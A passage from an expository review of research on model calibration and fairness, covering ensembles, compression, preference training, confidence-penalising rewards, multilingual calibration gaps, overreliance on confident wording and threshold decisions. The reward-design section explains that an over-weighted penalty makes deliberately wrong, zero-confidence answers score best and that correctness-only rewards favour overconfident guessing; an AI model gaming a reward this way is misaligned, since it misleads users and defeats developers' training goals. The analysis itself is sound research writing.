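For age prediction on FairFace, ensembling increased the gap in positive rates between men and women by as much as it increased accuracy. That gap could partly reflect a real age difference between the men and women in the photographs, so the growth in the true positive gap is stronger evidence of unequal benefit. Ensembling raised the true positive rate, which is the measure of equal opportunity, for men but not for women. It lowered the false positive rate for both groups, more so for women, and predictions became more accurate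 for both. The largest change came from adding a second network, and the effect was greater with larger networks.

Only four of the six FairFace comparisons showed a significant change in at least one fairness measure, and some of these changes narrowed the gap. The effects on chest X-rays were small, and Schweighofer and colleagues attribute this to the small gain from ensembling on that dataset.

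They attribute the unequal benefits to differences in how much the networks disagree about each group. Suppose three networks are each right on 80% of cases in both groups. If their errors in group A are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors in group B, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, so the ensemble creates a gap of 9.6 percentage points that none of the individual networks had.

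Schweighofer and colleagues average probabilities instead of counting votes, and measure disagreement by how much averaging helps. For each case, they take the logarithm of the ensemble's probability for the true answer and subtract the average of the logarithms of its members' probabilities. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true answer, the difference is 0.04. If both assign 0.7, it is zero. Groups differed greatly on this measure in comparisons where they benefited unequally, and only slightly in the others.

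Two experiments with pictures of shirts and T-shirts tested whether ensembles help some groups more because the networks disagree more about those groups. In the first, each example in one group showed the same picture twice, while each example in the other showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment. Networks could use either picture or both, so they disagreed more about the second group, and only that group benefited from the ensemble. In the second experiment, the researchers gradually replaced random noise with a second picture for one group, and the unequal benefit grew along with the disagreement. These results are good evidence for the explanation, although the second picture also added information. If the same holds for records about people, groups with less informative records may gain less from ensembling.

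Disagreement among an ensemble's members also determines how much the ensemble lowers confidence. Averaging conflicting forecasts gives a less confident forecast, but it doesn't reduce confidence in an error that all the networks share. An ensemble should therefore reduce overconfidence most for the group its members disagree about. Schweighofer and colleagues found that ensembles had a lower ECE than single networks on every task, but they reported ECE for each task as a whole rather than by group, so this prediction remains untested.

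The ensembles' better calibration made their unequal benefits easier to correct. A single network had similar accuracy at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, while the ensembles had a clear best threshold for each group. Setting these thresholds separately reduced the ensembles' gap for age prediction to that of the single networks without losing the gain in accuracy. The ensembles could also reach a gap of 5 points with little loss of accuracy, while the single networks became less accurate. The method requires knowing each person's group.

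In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion, that ensembles make models fairer. In one of their tests, an ensemble of 20 networks raised accuracy on the ten kinds of object classified least accurately from 22.0% to 28.1%, and on the ten classified most accurately from 86.2% to 87.4%. In another, networks classified hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. Accuracy for the under-represented male group, evidently the blond men, rose from 9.4% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%.

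Both studies point to the same mechanism, but they compare different groups. Ko and colleagues also found more disagreement in the groups that gained most, but in most tests they defined the groups by how badly a network did on them, and such groups have more room to improve. Part of the gain may also be a statistical artefact, because a network's worst classes will include some on which it was merely unlucky. Schweighofer and colleagues used age, gender and race, where the group with more disagreement can be the one that already does better. Their results are the better guide to differences between demographic groups, though the hair-colour test shows that a very badly served group can gain a lot. Ko and colleagues measured accuracy, so their study does not settle the effect on calibration either.

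### Compression

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits. Both slightly change the model's raw scores, which matters most when two answers are nearly tied. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that quantisation reverses the order of the top two answers exactly when it shifts their scores relative to each other by more than the original gap.

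Suppose there are two possible answers and the first one's score is higher by 0.2, which gives it a probability of 55%. If compression shifts the relative scores by 0.3 towards the second answer, the model switches to that answer with a confidence of 52%. If the first answer leads by 4, the same shift lowers its probability only from 98.2% to 97.6%. Compression would therefore change more answers for a group with more near-ties, even if it shifted the scores equally for everyone.

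Experiments on language models fit this account. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) compared models before and after quantisation to 4 bits per weight. According to the summary in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), quantisation lowered the probability of true answers, increased calibration error and had the largest effect where the original model was already uncertain. The size of such effects varies between model families.

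Checking accuracy alone may not reveal how pruning, or removing parts of a model, affects its calibration. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers, which combine information from different words, from two language models. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened as more layers were removed, and calibration sometimes changed much more than accuracy did. According to *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026), correcting confidence afterwards with a single temperature can raise or lower it everywhere but cannot restore distinctions between particular answers that the pruned model has lost.

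There is evidence that pruning harms rare categories more than common ones, but it concerns accuracy rather than calibration. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found that performance fell more on under-represented and complex classes as more weights were removed. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) examined errors by age and gender in photographs of celebrities, with up to 99% of the weights removed. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) measured how much each demographic group's loss increased after pruning. If the loss is cross-entropy, it rises both when answers become wrong and when probabilities become worse, so a larger increase for one group could partly reflect worse calibration, but the loss alone can't show whether it does.

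The results on near-ties and rare classes make it reasonable to predict that compression harms calibration more for rare groups, but none of these studies establishes it. A direct test would compare each group's confidence with its accuracy before and after compression. Even average effects are poorly known for some systems. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the interaction between quantisation and calibration as largely unexplored in models that combine images and text. *FairQuant* (2026) notes that most methods use overall performance to decide how precisely to store each part of a model, and adds a fairness penalty to this decision for medical image classifiers.

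### What preference training does to confidence

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers people like. They often collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

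where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. Suppose that people prefer a confident answer to an equally accurate but hesitant one 60% of the time. The fitted difference in reward is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. At the optimum,

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

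If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, a mild preference in the data for the confident answer raises its odds to about 58 to 1, so the new model gives that answer 98% of the time.

Reward models can also exaggerate preferences before this step. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined the data used to train several popular reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in their jargon, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them. The study covered length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, but not expressed confidence. Leng and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026),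 found that reward models often favour highly confident responses whether or not they are correct.

To measure the overall effect of this further training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested six open models before and after it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, while ECE rose by 0.131. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.118, and then to 0.167 when the researchers put the questions in the usual chat format. These ECE figures cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the model's chosen answer.

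### Rewards for correct answers

For mathematics and other questions with checkable answers, developers can reward correctness directly. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence it states. This training therefore does not penalize overconfidence. It also rewards guessing more than saying "I don't know", since a random guess among four options scores 0.25 on average and "I don't know" scores 0.

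One remedy is to subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Let c be the stated confidence, and let a right answer earn 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². The expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

If p is the probability that the answer is correct and c is the model's stated confidence, the slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the reward is highest when c equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. When c equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model still receives more reward for answers that are more likely to be correct.

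The penalty must not be too large. If it is doubled, the expected reward with honest confidence becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. On such questions, a model does better by giving an answer it is sure is wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0. Without a reward for being right, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns the maximum on every question.

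Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested these and other schemes on three small language models. The table gives one model's accuracy on questions about supplied documents. The researchers had removed some of the documents to make certain questions harder.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
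|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two schemes gave similar accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, the correctness-only model was the most overconfident of those the researchers compared, while the model trained with the single penalty was well calibrated. The pattern held across most datasets and models. Doubling the penalty eliminated about a sixth of the correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. If one group's questions are harder for a model, a badly designed reward could therefore reduce correct answers most for that group.

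The single penalty should in principle also calibrate confidence within groups, because it is lowest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right on that particular question. But this works only if the model can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. Tan and colleagues did not compare groups of users or topics, so the experiment shows only an average benefit.

Training objectives designed for fairness can themselves affect groups unequally. Parikh and colleagues found that training a model to hide group membership made its predictions strongly overconfident for the group with the lower outcome rate and underconfident for the other.

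### More confidence in answers presented as the model's own

The wording of a conversation can raise a model's confidence in the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a four-option question with one option given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They presented the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

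| How the researchers obtained confidence | Six open models, average | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | +15.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 points | +11.2 points |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +22.2 points |

Since only one of the four options can be right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. For the open models, the total ranged from 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. But the researchers supplied every option in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so at least part of the increase comes from the presentation alone.

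Presenting an answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence reduces this overconfidence without retraining. But the study reports averages over questions, and a change that lowers confidence for everyone could make estimates too low for a group whose answers were already well calibrated.

Developers' own documents are of little use for such comparisons. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported even average calibration.

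## Language models: confidence across languages and social groups

Outside researchers can make some of the comparisons that developers leave out. Languages are the easiest groups to compare, because a translated test has the same questions in every language and the right answers are already known. Social groups are harder to compare, and most studies of them examine how a model treats people mentioned in a text rather than how well it works for its users.

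### Three ways to read confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To measure the model's confidence on a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to 1, a measure they call token probability. For example, if A has 0.30, B has 0.10, and C and D have 0.05 each, with the rest spread over other tokens, the model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60.

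Stated confidence is a percentage or phrase that the model writes on request. It is available even when a company keeps the token probabilities private, but it is generated text and may not match those probabilities.

The third method measures agreement between samples. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence. If seven of ten answers are A, confidence is 0.70. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 1.

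### English-heavy text and tokenisation

Most language models are trained on much more English than any other language, so they have less evidence about what a right answer looks like in other languages. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, adds to the imbalance. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) applied the tokeniser of Qwen3, a Chinese model, to the same texts in 111 languages. Odia, an Indian language, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, and Hindi needed over four times as many. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Bangla, Hindi and Urdu need three to five times as many tokens as English.

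Language models tend to give worse answers when text is split into smaller pieces, mainly outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that deliberately splitting text this way generally lowered performance, though English held up comparatively well. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on time-zone questions fell as the tokeniser broke dates into more pieces, with a correlation of −0.74 in Hausa and only −0.15 in English. These results concern accuracy, not confidence.

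Splitting words into tokens can also distort confidence directly. For free-text answers, a common measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which avoids penalizing long answers for their length. Suppose a model gives a one-word answer a probability of 0.5. If the word is a single token, its confidence is 0.5. If the word is five tokens and the first makes the other four certain, its probability is still 0.5, but the geometric mean is 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.87. The model would therefore look more confident in a language with more tokens per word, even if it were no more accurate. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem because the model answers with one letter in every language.

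### More than 100 languages

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on two human-translated sets of multiple-choice questions, one in 15 languages and the other in 122. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and several date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives results for the 15-language set, with token probability as the measure of confidence.

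| Model family | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
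| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Confidence ranked answers better in English for every model family, and calibration was better in English for all but Olmo3, which was poorly calibrated in every language. LLaMA3 had the largest calibration gap, with an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Among the families that were better calibrated in English, Qwen3 had the smallest gap. It was trained on text in 119 languages, while its predecessor Qwen2.5 was trained on 29 and had a larger gap. The broader training text may explain the smaller gap, but Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text.

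ECE does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, was overconfident in English and in other languages. Zhou and colleagues describe LLaMA3 as underconfident outside English, where its average confidence was lower than its accuracy. But overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out in that average. In Chinese, LLaMA3 had an accuracy of 23% and an ECE of 0.419. At that accuracy, underconfidence can add at most 0.23 to the ECE, so some of the error must be overconfidence. When LLaMA3 answered maths problems by writing out its reasoning in Bengali, its accuracy was 18% and its ECE was as high as 0.69, which must be mostly overconfidence.

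A model can also have a low ECE and still be of little use to people who need answers. LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was only 0.082 because its confidence was roughly as low as its accuracy. It answered 27% of the questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA3) and normally computes token probabilities only after the last one. To find where the miscalibration arises, Zhou and colleagues computed them after every layer and recorded the probability given to the model's eventual answer. In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in a late-intermediate layer, from about the 24th onwards in LLaMA3, and then worsened.

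Their explanation is that the intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, while training mostly on English biases the last layers towards English. The pattern fits this explanation, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models on different mixes of languages.

Their remedy, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), needs no retraining. For each language, it uses a small set of questions with known answers to find the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer, then averages those layers' probabilities. Developers can then apply temperature scaling to the result.

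| Source of confidence | LLaMA3, ECE | LLaMA3, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 0.234 | 0.64 | 0.154 | 0.68 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.68 |
| LACE, one temperature per language | 0.043 | 0.73 | 0.049 | 0.68 |

A single temperature helped Aya, which was overconfident in every language, but not LLaMA3, whose calibration errors differed between languages. LACE has an advantage in the comparison because it adapts to each language, while the corrections to the last layer do not. LLaMA3's gain in AUROC is harder to get from temperature scaling, which barely changes ranking, but Aya had no such gain. LACE can also worsen calibration in English. On the maths problems, it cut LLaMA3's ECE in other languages from 0.384 to 0.193 but raised it in English from 0.148 to 0.181.

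### Instruction tuning in one language, confidence in another

Developers teach a model to follow instructions by training it on example requests and answers, mostly in English and other languages with plenty of text. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training makes a model more confident in languages that the examples do not cover (*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*). They trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 on several collections of examples. The table shows averages over 42 languages for one collection, OpenHermes.

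| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

In Yoruba, which was not in the training examples, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same. Preference training often follows this stage and can raise confidence further, as the previous section described.

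Huang and colleagues call the gains in accuracy marginal or non-existent. That description fits Llama-3.1 in the table better than Gemma2, which gained nearly 5 points. It fits their second test, in 29 languages, less well, because the average accuracy of all three models rose by 4 to 12 points. Mistral's calibration also improved slightly in that test. The Yoruba result shows the danger most clearly, because a user would see higher confidence in answers that were no better.

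Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the right token slightly below 1, removed most of the added miscalibration and hardly changed accuracy. It worked across languages even though the researchers applied it only to the original training examples.

### Sixteen African languages

The first section reported that confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones much better in English than in 16 African languages, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.60. Grimbly investigated whether confidence itself is worse in those languages or whether the questions are harder for the models. The main test has 500 four-option questions, which professionals translated from English. Seven models answered each question four times, with the options in different positions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, were released in 2024 and 2025, and have 7 to 32 billion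 parameters. They were right about 69% of the time in English and 35% in the African languages.

The difficulty of the questions affects AUROC because a model scores higher when its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Suppose half the questions in English are easy, and the model gives its answers 90% confidence and gets 90% right. The other half are hard, and it gives its answers 30% confidence and gets 30% right. Within each half, every answer has the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. Across all the questions it is 0.81, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong answers are to hard ones. If every question in another language were hard, AUROC there would be 0.5, even if the model's confidence on hard questions were equally accurate in both languages.

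Grimbly therefore compared the African results with different selections of English questions. In the table, a question's difficulty is how often the other models in the study got its English version wrong.

| English questions used in the comparison | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy falls to the African level | +0.024 |
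| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.048 |
| All, compared within ten bands of English difficulty | −0.157 |

The gap between English and African languages nearly disappears when the English questions are hard enough that accuracy is the same in both, because confidence also separates correct from incorrect answers poorly on hard English questions. On the hardest tenth of English questions, using a difficulty score based on 5,226 other models, the AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Lowering English accuracy by removing correct answers at random left the gap unchanged, so the gap comes from the kind of question and not merely the share of wrong answers.

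Within bands of English difficulty, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly scored difficulty and weighted the bands. But questions that are equally difficult in English are not equally difficult in Hausa or Yoruba. Accuracy in the African languages was lower in almost every band, and the AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of worse confidence estimates from that of harder questions. The accuracy-matched result alone could wrongly suggest there was no problem, while the raw gap alone does not show how much of it depends on difficulty.

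For users, the number of answers they can safely accept matters more than the cause. Grimbly ranked the answers in each African language from most to least confident and found the largest share a model could give without exceeding its error rate when answering every English question. That share was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). It was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most languages.

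Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. Of every 100 answers in an African language, about 35 are right. Even if the model were most confident in those 35, it could give only about 51 answers, 16 of them wrong, before exceeding the English error rate of 31%. Grimbly's exact figure for a perfect ranking is 50.8%. The rest of the fall, to 7.6%, comes from wrong answers in which the model is highly confident.

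Recalibration can't recover those lost answers if it keeps all the answers in the same order of confidence. Grimbly used Platt scaling, which passes each confidence score through a fitted rising curve. Fitting a separate curve for each model and language cut ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But a rising curve keeps the order, so the 76 most confident answers out of 1,000 are still the same ones, with the same mistakes, and the answer rate doesn't change. Users would get a more accurate idea of how unreliable the answers are, but no more answers that meet the standard.

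Raising the answer rate requires better answers or a signal that ranks them differently. Machine-translating the African-language questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06, and closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty. LACE improved LLaMA3's ranking, so it might also raise the answer rate, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure answer rates. Larger models did not close the gap. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 32-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

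The other ways of measuring confidence did no better. On the same questions, ECE in the African languages was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. For the three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 samples, selecting answers by agreement between samples never produced a group that met the English error rate.

The 7.6% figure is a diagnostic result rather than a forecast for a working service, because Grimbly chose each cut-off after seeing which answers were right. The questions were also translated, so they may not resemble what people in these countries ask. Four of the seven models were from the Qwen family.

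### Newer models and commercial services

The gaps are smaller in recent models, at least for languages with more speakers online. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models adapted to give software a probability for each option. Most were based on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, and all had 26 to 57 billion parameters. Across 13 languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

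For each model, Du and colleagues found the confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English. The same threshold gave 92.6% on average in the other languages and 90.0% in Tamil, where accepted answers were wrong twice as often as in English. Restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil would cut the answer rate to 60%, compared with 85% in English. Models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0.

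Even these figures may be too favourable, because a language model translated 21% of the non-English questions. When Du and colleagues gave models the same reading test in two Tamil translations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English on the human translation and 6.2 points lower on the machine translation. Machine translations may stay closer to the English wording, which would make them easier for the models.

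Using the same confidence threshold for every language can also reject correct answers. Yao (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 requests in 51 languages to three companies' services and accepted answers with at least 90% confidence. When a service answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English answer passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Accepted answers were rarely wrong, so the main problem was that correct answers in other languages were sent to a person unnecessarily. Translating requests into English nearly closed the gap in acceptance rates.

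### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

Some services send every question to a small, cheap model first, then pass the questions it answers with the least confidence to a larger one. If confidence differs between languages for reasons other than accuracy, access to the larger model will too. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) simulated this setup with pairs of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models from 2024 and 2025. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger ones 3 to 4 billion, all far smaller than leading systems.

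The researchers pooled questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and escalated the half with the smallest margin between the top two options. Across three tests and three model families, the escalation rates of the most and least escalated languages differed by 3 to 30 percentage points. They tested an equal quota as a remedy, which escalates the least confident half within each language. The table averages the nine combinations of test and model family.

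| Language | Share escalated from one pooled ranking | Accuracy, pooled ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English speakers would have received the least help from the larger model on average, though Bangla or Urdu had the lowest rate in four of the nine combinations. Equal quotas reduced overall accuracy only slightly, but they helped English, which already had the best results, and its average gap over Urdu grew from 13.2 points to 14.9. Quotas suit an operator who wants equal access to the larger model, while one who wants similar accuracy across languages may prefer the pooled ranking.

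Neither policy works well unless confidence can be used to identify the errors that the larger model would correct. On a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, using confidence to identify these errors was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51). Among the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time.

### How people respond to confident wording

The effect of a model's overconfidence on readers depends on how they interpret phrases such as "I think" or "it is definitely". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024. They prompted each model to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and to include a phrase showing its certainty. Native or advanced speakers rated the strength of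 GPT-4o's phrases, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated Llama's.

In a separate experiment, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each language pair (English with French, German or Japanese). Participants saw hard geography questions, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
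|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| The two multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the last row the overreliance risk. It is the error rate multiplied by the reliance rate, not a count of people accepting wrong answers. The two rates come from different questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. The calculation also covers only strongly worded answers. These were less frequent in Japanese, where 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak certainty, as is common in the language.

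Participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so Japanese users are not necessarily safer. A Japanese reader may see ordinary politeness in a hedge that an English reader would take as a warning. Translating the same phrases into every language would therefore convey different levels of confidence.

How strongly a model worded its answer was sometimes no guide to whether the answer was correct. Both Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak, moderate or strong. In German, for example, the smaller Llama model answered 77% of all questions wrongly, and 77% of its strongly worded answers were also wrong.

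### Adding confidence to tests of gender stereotypes

Tests of gender bias often use sentences that mention two people by their jobs and refer to one of them with a pronoun. A biased model may link "her" to the nurse and "his" to the physician whatever the sentence means. The usual score compares error rates for pronouns that match the stereotype and pronouns that don't. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, argue that this comparison overlooks differences in confidence, and propose a measure called UCerF.

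UCerF first converts the model's probabilities into a certainty between 0 and 1:

certainty = (k − 2^H) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy of their probabilities in bits. With two jobs, 2^H is 1 when one job has all the probability and 2 when they are tied, so certainty runs from 1 to 0. Each sentence then gets a score D, which is the certainty if the answer is right and minus the certainty if it is wrong. For a pair of sentences that differ only in the pronoun,

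UCerF = 1 − |D₁ − D₂| / 2

In one example, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness. With "her", the model Falcon-40B assigned a probability of 83.0% to the nurse and 1.7% to the physician, for a D of 0.897. With "his", it assigned 38.6% and 37.1%, for a D of almost zero. Both answers were right, so accuracy alone shows no bias. UCerF is 0.55, because the model was almost evenly split between the two when the pronoun went against the stereotype.

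Wang and colleagues tested ten open models, the newest from the 2024 Llama 3 family, on an older set of sentences and on 31,756 new ones that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. On the older set, Mistral-7B ranked fifth by differences in error rates but ninth by UCerF, because it was often confident in wrong answers that followed the stereotype.

On the new sentences with a clear right answer, Pythia-1B had the best UCerF score and the worst accuracy, at 64.5%. A model that splits its probability evenly every time scores a perfect 1, as does one that is equally confident in the wrong answer for both pronouns. UCerF measures consistency between two versions of a sentence, not calibration, so it should be reported alongside accuracy. The main tests also cover only "he" and "she" pronouns and US stereotypes about jobs.

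### Confidence when a model plays a person

Developers and social scientists often tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, examined how this changes the stated confidence of three 2024 models (Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o). They gave the models school, college and expert-level science questions in sets of ten. They asked for the answers in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, asked only how many of the ten the model could answer correctly.

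Asking for a model's confidence in a separate prompt often reduced overconfidence on hard questions. For GPT-4o on expert-level chemistry, expected calibration error was 0.485 when the model gave its answer and confidence together, and 0.161 with separate prompts. On easier questions, the separate prompt could make a model underconfident.

With this method, all three models predicted higher scores when told to be an expert and lower scores when told to be a layperson, but their accuracy changed little. An instruction such as "you are an expert physician" could therefore make a medical chatbot's confidence less trustworthy.

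Demographic roles had a similar but less consistent effect. Llama-3 and Claude 3 understated their scores in all of these roles and were less confident as a woman than as a man, while GPT-4o varied little. The results for race are harder to interpret because the paper's introduction describes the Asian role as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists it among the roles that made most models underconfident.

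The pronoun test varies a person in the text, and the role-playing test varies the person the model imitates, so neither measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy for actual users. When a woman asks a chatbot about a medicine, for example, its confidence could be wrong because of the subject she asks about, the dialect she writes in or what the model infers about her. Researchers could test the effect of these inferences by keeping a question fixed, varying only what the user mentions about themselves, and comparing confidence with accuracy. To test the effects of subject and dialect, they would need real questions from each group, with verified answers.

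## Decisions made by comparing a score with a threshold

Doctors, banks and police forces often turn an estimate into a decision by comparing it with a fixed number. A clinic may treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, and a police database may return every photograph that is similar enough to a suspect's face. Such a rule can treat equally ill people differently even when the threshold is the same for everyone, as in the earlier example of under-recorded illness.

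### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let N be the cost of a needless action, such as treating a healthy person. Let M be the cost of a missed case, meaning how much worse off an ill person is without treatment than with it. Among people with a true risk p, treating everyone costs (1 − p) × N per person on average, because a share 1 − p of them are healthy. Treating nobody costs p × M. Treatment is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, which rearranges to

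p > N / (N + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. If a missed case does four times as much harm as a needless treatment, t = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20.

The derivation uses the true risk, but the clinic sees only the score. Suppose one group has a true risk of 25% and a score of 15%. Its members should be treated but aren't, while people with the same true risk in an accurately scored group are treated. Of 100 such untreated people, 25 are ill, so the loss is 25 × 4 = 100 units. Treating all 100 would have caused a loss of 75 units, one for each healthy person, so the mistake adds 25 units. In general, a wrong decision adds a loss of |p − t| × (N + M) per person.

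### When an error changes the decision

A score can be far from the true risk without affecting anyone's treatment. The table applies the same 20% threshold and the same costs to five groups.

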